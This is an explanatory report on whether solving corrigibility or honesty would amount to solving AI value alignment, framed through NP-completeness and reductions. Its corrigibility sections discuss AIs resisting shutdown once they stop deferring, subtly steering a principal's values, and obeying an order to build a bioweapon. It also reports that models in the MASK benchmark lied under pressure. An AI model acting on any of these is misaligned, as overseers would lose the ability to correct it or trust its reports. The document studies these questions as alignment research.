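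Wang's machine resembles Shahaf and Amir's model in several ways, although its oracle is not a person. Both count the outside solver's work and allow the solver to make mistakes. In Wang's earlier version, the oracle's answers depended only on the current question. In the 2026 version, they can also depend on the conversation so far, much like the answers of a person who remembers it.

One of Wang's results is about asking an oracle the same question more than once. Suppose the oracle answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. If it stores its answer and repeats it, asking again doesn't help. If its answers are independent, the majority of three answers is right 89.6 percent of the time and the majority of five 94.2 percent. The same arithmetic applies to human oracles with a fixed chance of being right. But a person who hears the same question twice will probably give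 the same answer, so improving on 80 percent takes several people who don't all make the same mistakes.

Wang studies the cost of doing a task to a given standard with a given model. This cost is well defined, unlike "human-level", but it doesn't make any task complete, because the theory has no class of problems that all reduce to one of its members. The cost also has to be recalculated whenever the model is replaced.

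## What a proof of alignment-completeness would have to show

The definition of AI-completeness with human oracles specifies a class of problems and a rule for comparing them. Writers who call parts of alignment complete have offered neither. The definition below supplies both. It is modeled on NP-completeness and was written for this report rather than taken from a published source.

### A working definition

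An algorithm solves 3-SAT if it gives the right answer for every formula. In alignment, solving X, where X is a property such as honesty, means having a method for building systems that have X at a stated level of capability and with a stated reliability. Without the capability condition, a method for building pocket calculators would solve honesty, because calculators don't lie. The reliability condition is needed because otherwise a method could count as a solution even if it produced a dangerous system one time in ten.

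The rest follows the pattern of NP:

- X reduces to Y if some procedure turns any method for Y into a method for X, with an overhead below a stated limit.
- Y is alignment-hard if full value alignment reduces to Y.
- Y belongs to the class of alignment problems if Y reduces to full value alignment.
- Y is alignment-complete if it is alignment-hard and belongs to the class.

A proof that honesty is alignment-hard needs a procedure that turns any solution to honesty into full value alignment. Suppose one laboratory builds honest AIs by first building fully aligned ones and then training them never to lie. It can produce full value alignment, but only because it solved that problem first. Another laboratory might make its AIs honest without changing their goals. The procedure must work for both laboratories, so it can rely on the AIs' honesty and capability but not on how anyone built them.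 In the same way, a program that solves 3-SAT with an oracle for independent set uses only the oracle's answers.

A reduction can be less reliable than the method it uses. Suppose the procedure asks an honest AI 1,000 questions and fails if a single answer is wrong. If each answer is independently right 99.9 percent of the time, the procedure succeeds only 37 percent of the time. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it needs answers that are right about 99.999 percent of the time. A proof therefore has to state how reliable the method for Y must be and how reliable the result is.

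The proof also has to establish in advance that the procedure works, because people can't rely on checking the result afterwards. If a reduction produces a bad assignment for a 3-SAT formula, anyone can find out by plugging it in. Nobody has a quick test for full value alignment, and the halting-problem construction that Nayebi used for corrigibility rules out a program that could check every agent for full value alignment.

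The class also has the weakness of being defined as whatever reduces to full value alignment, which makes full value alignment complete by definition. NP is defined independently of satisfiability, so Cook had to prove that satisfiability is complete for it. Calling honesty alignment-complete therefore means only that honesty and full value alignment are equivalent, apart from the overhead. This is a more modest kind of claim than NP-completeness, though complexity theorists make similar claims about other problems.

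### What counts as the whole problem

The definition depends on what "all of alignment" means, which varies from person to person. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses a fairly weak standard with four conditions. First, nobody has lost control, meaning that AIs seeking power against their designers' and users' intentions have not become the dominant actors on the planet. Second, some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligence. Third, those people have built superintelligent agents. Fourth, they can safely get the agents to use the agents' main beneficial abilities, about as well as the agents would if they were trying their best.

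People could escape disaster without meeting Carlsmith's conditions. They could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or "handle" it by building agents that they can safely use only for a few things, such as mathematical research. A solution in Carlsmith's sense also does not require the AI to have ideal motives, because safety can come partly from limits on what the AI can do.

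Carlsmith contrasts this with several stricter standards. The closest to full value alignment is "complete alignment", in which superintelligent AIs fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. He doesn't think the main benefits require it, though he excludes from them a few that do almost by definition, such as telling an AI to optimize the world without limits and without ever accepting correction.

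The choice between these standards can reverse a verdict on completeness, so two people could agree on every fact about corrigibility and still disagree about whether it is "as hard as alignment". Suppose we had a method for building superintelligent assistants that do the tasks people give them, accept correction and can be shut down. The method would leave fairly little to do under Carlsmith's standard, so corrigibility might well pass the hardness test. Complete alignment would require much more, because the method leaves open the whole question of what people value.

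A weaker standard for solving alignment makes it harder for a problem to belong to the class. Carlsmith counts an AI as going rogue if it deliberately misrepresents its motives or abilities, so a solution in his sense would rule out the worst lies about safety. It wouldn't necessarily stop the AI from telling a user that a bad poem is good. Honesty in general could therefore fall outside the class, even if full value alignment would make an AI honest.

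Some standards are too strong for any property of a single system to meet. Carlsmith's "permanent safety", for example, requires that people never lose control. Even full value alignment might fail the hardness test under this standard, since one group's aligned AI may not be able to stop another group from building a dangerous one.

Carlsmith also suggests getting from his weaker standard to the stricter ones by asking the safe superintelligences for help. If this always worked, complete alignment would reduce to his version of the problem, with the AIs' own research as most of the overhead. But he allows that the AIs might report that they can't find a safe way to build more powerful successors. He replies that people wouldn't have done better without them. That is a good reason to ask for their help, but a reduction requires that their help always be enough.

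### Membership and hardness as separate questions

If the whole problem is full value alignment, a target can pass both tests, only one, or neither. Each row of the table gives a candidate target.

| Would full value alignment supply it? (membership) | Would it supply full value alignment? (hardness) | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An adviser that always names the action that best serves what people value |
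| Yes | No | A household robot that never needlessly breaks a vase |
| No | Yes | A method for making an AI pursue any goal its builders describe, good or bad |
| No | No | Corrigibility, on one view of it |

The adviser resembles the Advisor that Muehlhauser called FAI-complete. Someone with such an adviser could add a program that carries out each recommendation, and the combined system would pursue what people value. Conversely, someone with a fully aligned AI could ask it what to do, and it would answer as long as people value honest, direct answers.

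A fully aligned household robot would avoid breaking its owner's vase because the owner cares about it. Developers can probably already train a robot to avoid vases. If an easy procedure could turn that method into full value alignment, full value alignment would be easy to achieve too.

The third candidate, being able to give an AI any goal its builders can describe, is the counterpart of the halting problem, which is NP-hard but outside NP. Builders with this ability could describe the goal as "whatever people would value after careful reflection". This assumes that the method accepts such an indirect description, since otherwise they would have to write out human values first. But a method for full value alignment builds only AIs that pursue what people value, so it can't produce one that turns the world into paperclips, and a fully aligned AI would refuse to design one.

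Corrigibility is in the last row because of an argument that Carlsmith describes without fully accepting. An agent that wants something usually has a reason to stay in existence and keep its goals, so that later versions of itself will go on pursuing them. A fully aligned AI might therefore resist a correction that would make its values worse, in which case full value alignment doesn't supply corrigibility. Carlsmith adds that people who make this argument generally recommend corrigibility as a more modest first aim, so they presumably don't expect it to supply full alignment. Both claims are disputed, and someone who rejected either could move corrigibility to another row.

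Armstrong's observation that minimal targets need some knowledge of human values doesn't settle either half. It shows that achieving such a target is at least as hard as acquiring that knowledge, which full value alignment also requires. But problems that share a requirement need not reduce to each other. Counting the edges of a graph and finding its largest independent set both require reading the whole graph, yet counting edges is easy and isn't NP-hard unless P equals NP.

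Showing that a problem requires knowledge of human values doesn't prove membership either. An AI that swindles people would need to know a great deal about human values, but a method for full value alignment wouldn't produce such an AI. The example also shows why even complete knowledge of human values wouldn't make a target alignment-hard. An AI can have that knowledge without wanting to act on it for people's benefit, and the reduction would still have to supply that motivation.

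### Why the overhead needs a limit

If P equaled NP, deciding whether a number is even would be NP-complete. A polynomial-time program could decide whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, then output 2 if it is and 3 if it isn't. The same kind of reduction would work for every problem in P except the one whose answer is always yes and the one whose answer is always no.

Alignment-completeness becomes trivial if the permitted overhead is enough to solve full value alignment from scratch. Given a robot that avoids breaking vases, the reduction could ignore the robot, do all the research itself and deliver a fully aligned AI. Provided that enough research would succeed at all, every alignment problem would reduce to every other, so they would all be complete.

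The limit therefore has to be well below the work needed to solve the whole problem from scratch. Suppose, as an invented example, that the whole problem would take 10,000 researcher-years and the limit is 500. Honesty would be alignment-hard if a method for building honest AIs left 300 researcher-years of work, but not if it left 6,000, though the method would still be a great help. Nobody knows the real figures, but a claim of completeness implies that the remaining work is below the limit.

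A fixed limit also rules out the shortcut that Karp used to extend Cook's result. Two polynomial-time reductions in a row still take polynomial time, but researcher-years add up and can exceed a fixed limit. Twenty reductions in a row, each within the limit of 500 researcher-years, could take as much work as solving full value alignment from scratch. Someone who proved that full value alignment reduces to honesty, and that honesty reduces to some third target, would have to add the researcher-years for both reductions before calling the third target alignment-hard.

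A limit that grew with the size of the problem would avoid this, but alignment has no obvious counterpart to the length of a formula. One possibility is the capability of the AI, so that a reduction would count as efficient if the effort it required rose slowly as systems became more capable. However, there is no agreed scale of capability. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that the same safety techniques have to work at every level of capability. If each level needs its own technique, there is no single method whose required effort could be tracked across levels.

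The overhead also comes in two forms, which match a distinction Carlsmith makes about the "alignment tax", the extra time and other resources that safety requires. Developers spend part of these resources once, when they create a safe AI, and part every time they use it. He gives the example of a safety measure that makes an AI run 1,000 times slower, which would destroy much of its value however easy the measure was to invent. A reduction that needs a person to approve every action has a similar overhead. If the AI takes 100,000 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, about 208 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to keep up.

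Finally, the limit has to specify whose work counts. Carlsmith expects AIs that help with the stricter standards to be "doing effectively all the work". If only human effort counts, any safe AI that is good enough at research could turn out to be alignment-hard, whatever kind of safety it has. Its research skill would account for most of the result, and its honesty or corrigibility would matter mainly by letting people trust its reports. Counting the AI's research as well would show how much of the problem the safety property had solved.

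### Between easy and complete

Alignment targets that have turned out much harder than they looked may still be easier than full value alignment. Similarly, Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. Factoring may be one of them.

The proof constructs such a problem by altering satisfiability. It uses two lists, one of every polynomial-time algorithm and one of every polynomial-time reduction. The new problem starts with the same answers as satisfiability and keeps them, as formulas get longer, until the first algorithm on the list gets an answer wrong. The algorithm must eventually make a mistake, because otherwise it would solve satisfiability in all but a finite number of cases, and P would equal NP.

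For the next stretch of lengths, the answer is always no, until the first reduction on the list fails to translate satisfiability into the new problem. This has to happen too, because a problem whose answer was always no from then on would have only finitely many "yes" instances, which a program could store in a table. The construction then moves on to the second algorithm, the second reduction and so on. Every algorithm fails somewhere, so the problem isn't in P, and every reduction fails somewhere, so it isn't NP-complete. It stays in NP because the stretches are long enough for a program to work out quickly which one a formula is in.

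No one would want to solve this problem for its own sake, but some natural problems may also lie in between. One candidate is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of steps, for graphs with n vertices, is n raised to a multiple of log n. If the multiple were 1 and the logarithm base 2, the exponent would be about 10 for a graph with 1,000 vertices and 20 for a graph with a million.

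The algorithm is still not polynomial-time, because a polynomial has a fixed exponent, but it is much faster than anyone expects for an NP-complete problem. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the algorithm would solve every problem in NP at a similar speed. Nobody has proved that graph isomorphism is outside P, so it remains only a candidate.

An alignment target could be hard to reach without being alignment-complete. Corrigibility, for example, could take decades of research and, once solved, leave most of full value alignment still to do. Ladner's theorem shows that, if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete. It doesn't prove the same for alignment, because nobody has shown that alignment problems behave like NP.

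### Reductions and beliefs about hardness

Completeness proofs also don't show that anything is difficult. In October 2026 two well-known assumptions about difficulty turned out to be false, but the reductions that researchers had built on them remained correct.

One assumption was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The other was about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network. The textbook method for that takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and many researchers assumed that nobody could. Researchers used a strict kind of reduction to connect other problems to these two. If A reduces to B in this sense, any algorithm that lowers the usual exponent for B gives an algorithm that lowers the usual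 exponent for A.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and extended it. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's constant factors are enormous.

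Many problems are equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths, meaning that strict reductions run in both directions. They include finding the second-shortest route between two points and measuring the difference between two tree-shaped structures, such as folded RNA molecules. All of them got faster algorithms at once, without separate work on each. The NP-complete problems are connected in the same way, and there are tens of thousands of them, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

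Problems that are only 3SUM-hard did not benefit because, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, "the reductions go the other way". One such problem is deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. The standard reduction turns each number a into the point (a, a³), because three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. For example, 1, 2 and −3 become (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which lie on a line with slope 7. A fast way to find three points on a line would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SUM. But most sets of points don't lie on the curve y = x³, so a fast algorithm for 3SUM doesn't help with them.

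The same thing happened to the problem of finding five numbers that add up to zero. 3SUM reduces to it, but nobody knows a reduction in the other direction, so the October result did not give a faster algorithm for it. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave one, using a different approach that works for every odd number of terms.

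The old reductions are still correct, but they are no longer evidence that their target problems are hard. In *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Fischer (2026) recovers much of that evidence by reducing from another problem, finding four or more equally spaced numbers in a set. For many geometric problems, such as moving a rod past obstacles, the old proof works with almost no changes. It doesn't work for finding three points on a line, so whether that problem has a substantially faster algorithm is now an open question.

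The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, holds that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it with slightly faster algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that depended on the hypothesis still hold under a weaker one from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. As in the earlier case, researchers kept the reductions and replaced the belief about difficulty.

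The discouraging conclusion from alignment-completeness also depends on the belief that full value alignment is extremely hard. If someone found a reliable way to build honest AIs, a proof that full value alignment reduces to honesty would still hold, and it would then show how to use those AIs to achieve full value alignment.

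## Whether solving corrigibility would solve value alignment

On one view, corrigibility is not alignment-complete, because neither corrigibility nor full value alignment would produce the other. Both parts of this claim have critics, and the disagreement is partly about what "corrigible" means.

Corrigibility in its original and narrowest sense, which Nayebi uses, means that the agent doesn't interfere with correction but can otherwise have any goal. The wiki entry *Corrigibility* describes a stronger version in which the agent would also help with correction, for instance by rebuilding its shutdown button after an accident destroyed it. The entry leaves this out of the main definition because people might not want an AI to take an active part in its own shutdown.

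Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them. An AI that also wanted to cure cancer would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't cure anything once it was off. Harms's AI would fetch coffee or work on a cure only because its principal had asked, and it would have no moral views of its own.

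Harms uses an example to show how corrigibility differs from value alignment. Alice sends her agent out for groceries. She is sad today and has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up, but she didn't ask for any. A sale leaves the agent with spare money, and it thinks she would want ice cream if she were there. Harms and a reader agreed that a fully aligned agent would buy the ice cream and a corrigible one would not.

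### How obedience might turn into shared values

In January 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes on LessWrong, argued that this difference fades with time. He starts from an AI that is corrigible in Harms's sense and leaves aside how hard it would be to build. His argument can be read as a reduction of value alignment to corrigibility:

1. Build an AI that is corrigible to one principal.
2. Let it work for that principal. As it follows instructions and accepts corrections, it learns more and more about what the principal wants.
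3. As the principal comes to trust it, they give it broader instructions, and it needs fewer of them.
4. When an instruction conflicts with what the principal really values, the AI explains the conflict and the principal changes the instruction.

McCluskey thinks the result would probably become "indistinguishable from a value-aligned AI". The procedure resembles a Turing reduction because it consults the corrigible AI many times and each instruction depends on earlier results. The table continues Alice's story with invented instructions.

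| Alice's instruction | What the agent does with the spare money | What Alice still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Buy what is on the list | Brings it back | Everything else she might want |
| Buy what is on the list and spend the change on something I'd like | Buys ice cream | Whether it has guessed her tastes correctly |
| Run the household budget and ask me about anything over $200 | Saves it for a boiler repair | Large purchases |
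| Manage my affairs as I would if I had time to think, and warn me about anything I might regret | Whatever it expects her to endorse | Whether it understands her considered wishes |

The agent behaves quite differently from an aligned one under the first instruction, but almost the same under the last. Alice's instruction also gives the agent a motive that knowledge alone would not, because a corrigible agent uses what it knows for her benefit once she tells it to.

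The overhead is Alice's time and judgment. Suppose that under the last instruction the agent makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 99.9 percent of them right. To find the ten mistakes herself, she would have to review all 10,000 decisions, which would take about 167 hours at a minute each. If she relies on the agent to point them out, she will miss any that it doesn't recognize as mistakes.

McCluskey's main conclusion is weaker than the reduction. He claims only that switching from corrigibility to another target at any point on the way to superintelligence would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. That could be true even if the AI never became fully aligned.

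### Doing what people mean and doing what they want

One critic replied that an AI could do what people say, what they mean or what they want, and that Harms's AI does what they mean. It works out the intention behind an instruction and warns of bad consequences, but it goes ahead if the principal insists, even if it rightly expects them to regret it. Harms's extreme example is a principal who orders a bioweapon. The AI should check repeatedly that they understand the consequences and then build it, whereas a fully aligned AI would refuse.

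McCluskey answered that for most people, what they mean will converge with what they want once they have superhuman help, because they will choose to give broader instructions. He did weaken his earlier claim that the AI would eventually need no instructions, saying instead that it would not need a continuing series of them.

The critic responded that the closer an AI comes to doing what people want, the more it acquires the problems of value alignment. Alice's last instruction is an example, because she could check the agent's first shopping trip against her list but has nothing similar for checking whether it follows her considered wishes. The reduction may still succeed, but its last step involves much of the work that value alignment would have required from the start. McCluskey accepts that someone eventually has to translate values into behavior, and thinks it is safer to do this later,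 with a capable AI to help.

Another commenter complained that the definition already contained the conclusion, because being confident that an AI was corrigible would require solving value learning. Armstrong (2018) had made a more detailed argument of this kind eight years earlier in *The limits of corrigibility*. He imagines the valet of a billionaire who wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet could draw the billionaire's attention to administrative costs, to animals or to people in his own community. Each would fit the billionaire's present values but lead him to a different choice.

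Even if the valet never lies or threatens, Armstrong points out that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant conversation, so a list of forbidden methods can't define corrigibility. The definition has to compare what the billionaire ends up valuing with what he ideally should value, and an AI that can make this comparison has done almost all the work of finding out what he values. Corrigibility in this strong sense is alignment-hard nearly by definition, but solving it first saves little work. Armstrong still expects weaker versions to be useful as temporary aids along the way.

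In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it is trying to change the user's values, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to tell more and more elaborate lies to keep up the deception, which is a blatant failure of corrigibility. Wei Dai replied that an honest AI could mislead people too. It might explain the arguments about a moral question very clearly but give some kinds of argument slightly too much weight, leading the user to adopt a mistaken view. The user could question the AI and find nothing wrong. Dai also asked whether a corrigible AI should defer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the present user, which means that the AI would defer to the user even after they had adopted the mistaken view. He agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this problem,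 but considered it less urgent and noted that people can also reach wrong moral conclusions without AI. The exchange exposes a gap in McCluskey's fourth step, where the AI helps the principal discover what they value.

### Whose values the AI would end up with

Even if every step works, the reduction aligns an AI only with its principal, while full value alignment, as defined here, concerns what people in general value. A critic of McCluskey's argument imagined several rival politicians or technology magnates, each with a corrigible superintelligence. The AIs would be no more moral or peaceful than the people they served, and would pursue those people's conflicts with superhuman skill. AIs that had learned human values would instead try to prevent a war between the rivals.

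McCluskey excludes conflicts between principals from his argument. He assumes that the benefits of corrigibility depend on how reasonable the principal is, and he thinks most doubts about corrigibility come down to a worry that people aren't fit to be in charge. He may be right, but this limits how far value alignment reduces to corrigibility, because someone still has to choose a wise principal and keep rivals from using similar AIs for worse ends. That political work could take as much effort as the technical part.

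Harms also relies on a wise principal, and likes to imagine about five people, chosen by governments for their wisdom, benevolence and stability, who have to agree on what to tell the AI. One reader thought this might be a dealbreaker because they didn't trust governments to find such people. Harms doesn't trust governments to do it either, and agreed that the plan would fail without acceptably wise principals.

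### Harms's view of superintelligence

Harms doubts that oversight would work if the AI were much more capable than the principal. A preschooler can't check an adult's plans, however sincerely the adult wants to be corrected. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should slow down until its principal can follow, and that a principal who orders it to go faster is misusing it. He estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that people would need an AI to work faster, or in more complicated ways, than a team of wise operators could verify.

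McCluskey thinks the preschooler example misleads people because they picture an ordinary adult with goals of their own. He also doubts the child has a good alternative, since it would be no better at training an AI to share its values. And people already rely on experts they can't check. For example, a driver who trusts a mechanic's honesty can accept that better wheel alignment saves fuel without following the reasoning.

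Harms hopes that a few inventions or actions would end the most dangerous period, so that the AI wouldn't have to work beyond human oversight for long. One suggestion is to ask it for a complete guide to building a truly friendly AI, and then follow the guide with its help. This is also a reduction, and it closely resembles Yudkowsky's idea of asking an Oracle AI for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. In this version, the corrigible AI never comes to share human values itself, but does the research for a second AI that will. Harms ranks the guide behind a plan to detect and stop dangerous AI projects, because people are too confused about ethics to be sure that the guide is right.

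The starting point of both reductions is also vague. Harms tried to define corrigibility mathematically, by measuring how much better an outcome is, according to a person's values, when the person acts on those values instead of some others. In simplified form, the AI maximizes the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

over possible sets of values v and v′. Here f(a, b) is the outcome that the AI brings about for someone who has values a and acts as if they had values b. The v in front scores that outcome according to v.

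Suppose that half of all people prefer tea and half prefer coffee. The drink a person prefers scores 1 and the other scores 0. An obedient AI brings whatever people ask for. If v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel. If they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.5.

Now suppose an AI can tell what people prefer. If they ask for a drink they don't prefer, it brings them that drink. If they ask for the one they prefer, it burns down the kitchen, which scores −10 for everybody. When v and v′ are the same, the terms still cancel. When they differ, the score is 1 − (−10) = 11, so the average is 5.5. This AI scores eleven times as high as the obedient one. But people usually ask for what they prefer, so it would nearly always burn down the kitchen.

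Harms found this flaw while working on a toy problem, considered two repairs, found problems with both and abandoned the formula. He still thinks corrigibility is the least dangerous target for anyone determined to build a superintelligence. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he called the plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser. By then almost nobody had tested the idea, and it had no training runs or benchmarks.

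### Whether an AI stays corrigible while it learns

Much of the early optimism about corrigibility came from Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano argues that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would want that idea to improve, so it will help build successors that understand those preferences better. He compares corrigibility to a basin in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, so designers only have to get close enough. He adds that corrigibility eventually leads to aligned behavior, which amounts to claiming that solving corrigibility would solve value alignment.

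Jeremy Gillen rejects the basin-of-attraction metaphor for corrigibility in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Suppose an engineer has to build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The tests will soon reveal leaks and drag, which the engineer can fix, but they won't show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, the engineer needs a theory of waves, rust and stress.

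An AI's equivalent of the storm comes after it has run ten or so large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen compares hidden flaws in an AI to habits that keep a person's parents and teachers happy until the person examines those habits and decides they aren't worth keeping. An AI's deference might be a habit like this. Early tests wouldn't reveal that, and the AI might not know it either. Developers could train away each failure they saw without learning whether they had removed its cause.

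A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice such a problem as it arose and report it. Gillen accepted that this might sometimes happen, but expected most changes of this kind to be quick once the AI started thinking about them. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose religious faith in stages, and Gillen thought the comparison was fair. It is therefore uncertain how much warning developers would get.

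McCluskey dismissed Gillen's argument as a general claim that alignment is hard, which gives no reason to prefer another target. This is a reasonable reply about strategy, but Gillen's argument matters more for the claim that solving corrigibility would solve value alignment. In complexity theory, an oracle stays the same however many questions a program asks it. But the AI that serves as the oracle in McCluskey's reduction changes, because it has to learn a great deal about its principal and become much more capable. Gillen expects corrigibility to fail during this kind of learning.

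Someone could answer that a solution to corrigibility must, by definition, work at the capability level the reduction needs. Gillen's objection would then no longer apply, but the reduction would have to start with an AI that stays corrigible as it becomes superintelligent, which he thinks current methods can't produce.

Gillen persuaded Harms, who had also used the basin metaphor, to withdraw it. Harms now distinguishes between how closely an AI's behavior matches that of a perfectly corrigible AI and how much the AI would have to change to become one. An AI may behave almost perfectly, yet its developers might have to switch to a different architecture and build a nearly new mind to remove the last flaws.

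### Whether a fully aligned AI would accept correction

The membership half of alignment-completeness is whether a method for full value alignment would also produce corrigible AIs. A fully aligned AI needs no corrections, so its builders might not mind if it refused one. But corrigibility in the original sense means accepting corrections whether or not they are a good idea.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has tried to get deference out of value alignment. He would give an AI the goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain about what they are. If someone reaches for the off-switch, the AI has evidence that it has misunderstood what they want, which gives it a reason to let them turn it off.

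In an invented example, an AI has a plan that is worth +10 to people if the AI has understood them and −10 if it hasn't. People can tell which, and will block a bad plan. If the AI is 60 percent sure of the plan, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting people decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a blocked plan is worth 0. At 99 percent, the values are 9.8 and 9.9. At 100 percent they are equal, so the AI gains nothing by deferring. If waiting for an answer lowers the expected value by 0.5, acting at once is better when the AI is more than 95 percent sure.

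An AI that defers only because people know something it doesn't will stop once it has learned all it can from them. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In an exchange with Russell published on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky argued that the AI will stop deferring once it expects further evidence isn't worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It can also foresee this point and protect itself by refusing shutdown while it learns the rest.

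Russell replied that an AI would become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth at the start. If its final estimate of human preferences were 0.1 percent off, he said, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve on their own. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would lead an AI to values so far from human ones that maximizing them would destroy everything people care about.

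They disagree here about how bad it would be to get an AI's values slightly wrong. The membership question concerns a perfect learning rule, and Yudkowsky's simpler point is that such a rule would produce an AI that did what people valued but still didn't let them shut it down. The refusal would be harmless, because the AI would be right. But an AI with slightly wrong values would refuse for the same reason, so people couldn't tell from the refusal which kind they had built.

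A commenter on Gillen's essay thought that a good reasoner would never stop listening. Thirty bits of evidence are enough to overturn odds of about a billion to one, and if people were plainly terrified of what the AI was doing, not just confused, it ought to suspect that it had missed something. This is a safeguard, but it works only if people can convince the AI. Gillen objected that such an AI stops being correctable after enough learning, whereas corrigibility is meant to keep it correctable despite its designers' mistakes.

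Christiano avoids the problem by aligning the AI with its overseer's short-term preferences. These include wanting it to stop when they press the off-switch, so this "act-based" agent stops because they want it to, without having to learn anything from the press. He thinks this takes little knowledge of human values, since it is easy to predict that people don't want a robot to lie to them or ignore the switch. A smarter AI should find it easier still. But he considers corrigibility fragile in an AI that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of promoting them, because a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries.

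So Christiano's kind of alignment provides corrigibility, but it isn't full value alignment. Harms gives an example in which the two could lead an AI to act differently. A spaceship's captain orders the AI to shut down while it is repairing the life-support system. An AI with a built-in rule to obey at once would switch off, and the crew might die. Harms's AI would explain the danger and offer to finish the repair first. If the captain still insisted, an AI that served short-term preferences would presumably stop. A fully aligned AI would stop only if people valued having the final say even over a fatal mistake, and in this case few probably would.

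### Which half holds

The answers depend on the definition:

| What "corrigible" means | Would it supply full value alignment? | Would full value alignment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't interfere with correction | No. People could replace a bad goal but would still have to find a good one | Only if people value the final say even when they are wrong |
| Has the sole goal of keeping its principal in control (Harms) | Perhaps, for a wise principal, if the AI stays corrigible as it learns | No. A fully aligned AI would refuse to build the bioweapon |
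| Serves its overseer's short-term preferences (Christiano) | Perhaps, on the same conditions | Not always, because short-term preferences can conflict with what people value |
| Leads people only to what they should ideally value (Armstrong) | Yes, nearly by definition | Yes, because it would have no reason to lead them anywhere else |

Nayebi's five-part agent, which waits for approval before it acts, is closest to the first row. Only Armstrong's strong definition passes both tests, because it already includes knowledge of what people value. Harms's version passes the hardness test more easily if the AI's own research doesn't count as overhead, because people could then ask the AI for a guide to building a friendly AI.

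## Whether solving honesty would solve value alignment

People with an honest and very capable AI could ask it "What should we do?" and follow its advice. This makes honesty look alignment-hard, and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about Oracle AIs relied on a similar question. The reduction would start with any method for building honest AIs and ask one of them this question at every decision. The only overhead would be carrying out the answers.

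The reduction also requires that the question has an answer, that the AI knows it, and that people can understand it and carry it out. The answer must include everything that matters. Any of these conditions can fail even if the AI is perfectly honest.

### What an honest answer depends on

Suppose a town asks an AI whether to dam its river. If the AI knows nothing about rivers, it can honestly reply "I don't know," which doesn't help the town. Honesty only gives people access to what the AI believes, so reducing value alignment to honesty can't give them more than the AI knows.

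That knowledge has to cover values as well as facts. An AI could predict the dam's effects on fish, floods and electricity prices better than any engineer and still have no view on whether cheap power is worth flooding a valley. Language models may learn much about values from text, but that knowledge would come from the AI's capability rather than its honesty, so two equally honest AIs could differ greatly in how much they contribute to value alignment.

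*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests language models for honesty and accuracy separately. Researchers find out what a model believes, pressure it to lie, and check whether its answer still matches the belief. A model that truthfully reports a false belief counts as honest but inaccurate. Many of the leading models they tested lied under pressure.

Even an AI that knows everything relevant might believe that the town's question has no answer, because half the residents would rather keep the valley and half would rather have the electricity. The town could instead ask what it would choose after careful thought, which sounds more like a question of fact. The AI might then truthfully report that the residents would choose the dam if they heard from the engineers first and the valley if they heard from the farmers first, so someone would still have to choose.

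People don't have to follow an AI's reasoning if they have good grounds to trust it, but they need to understand its conclusion. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. In their example, if ten guests catch flu from a virus at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the word refers to something real. If a poisoner made the same guests ill, the AI should say there was no miasma. If an AI's concepts were much further from ours, many of its conclusions would have no good translation.

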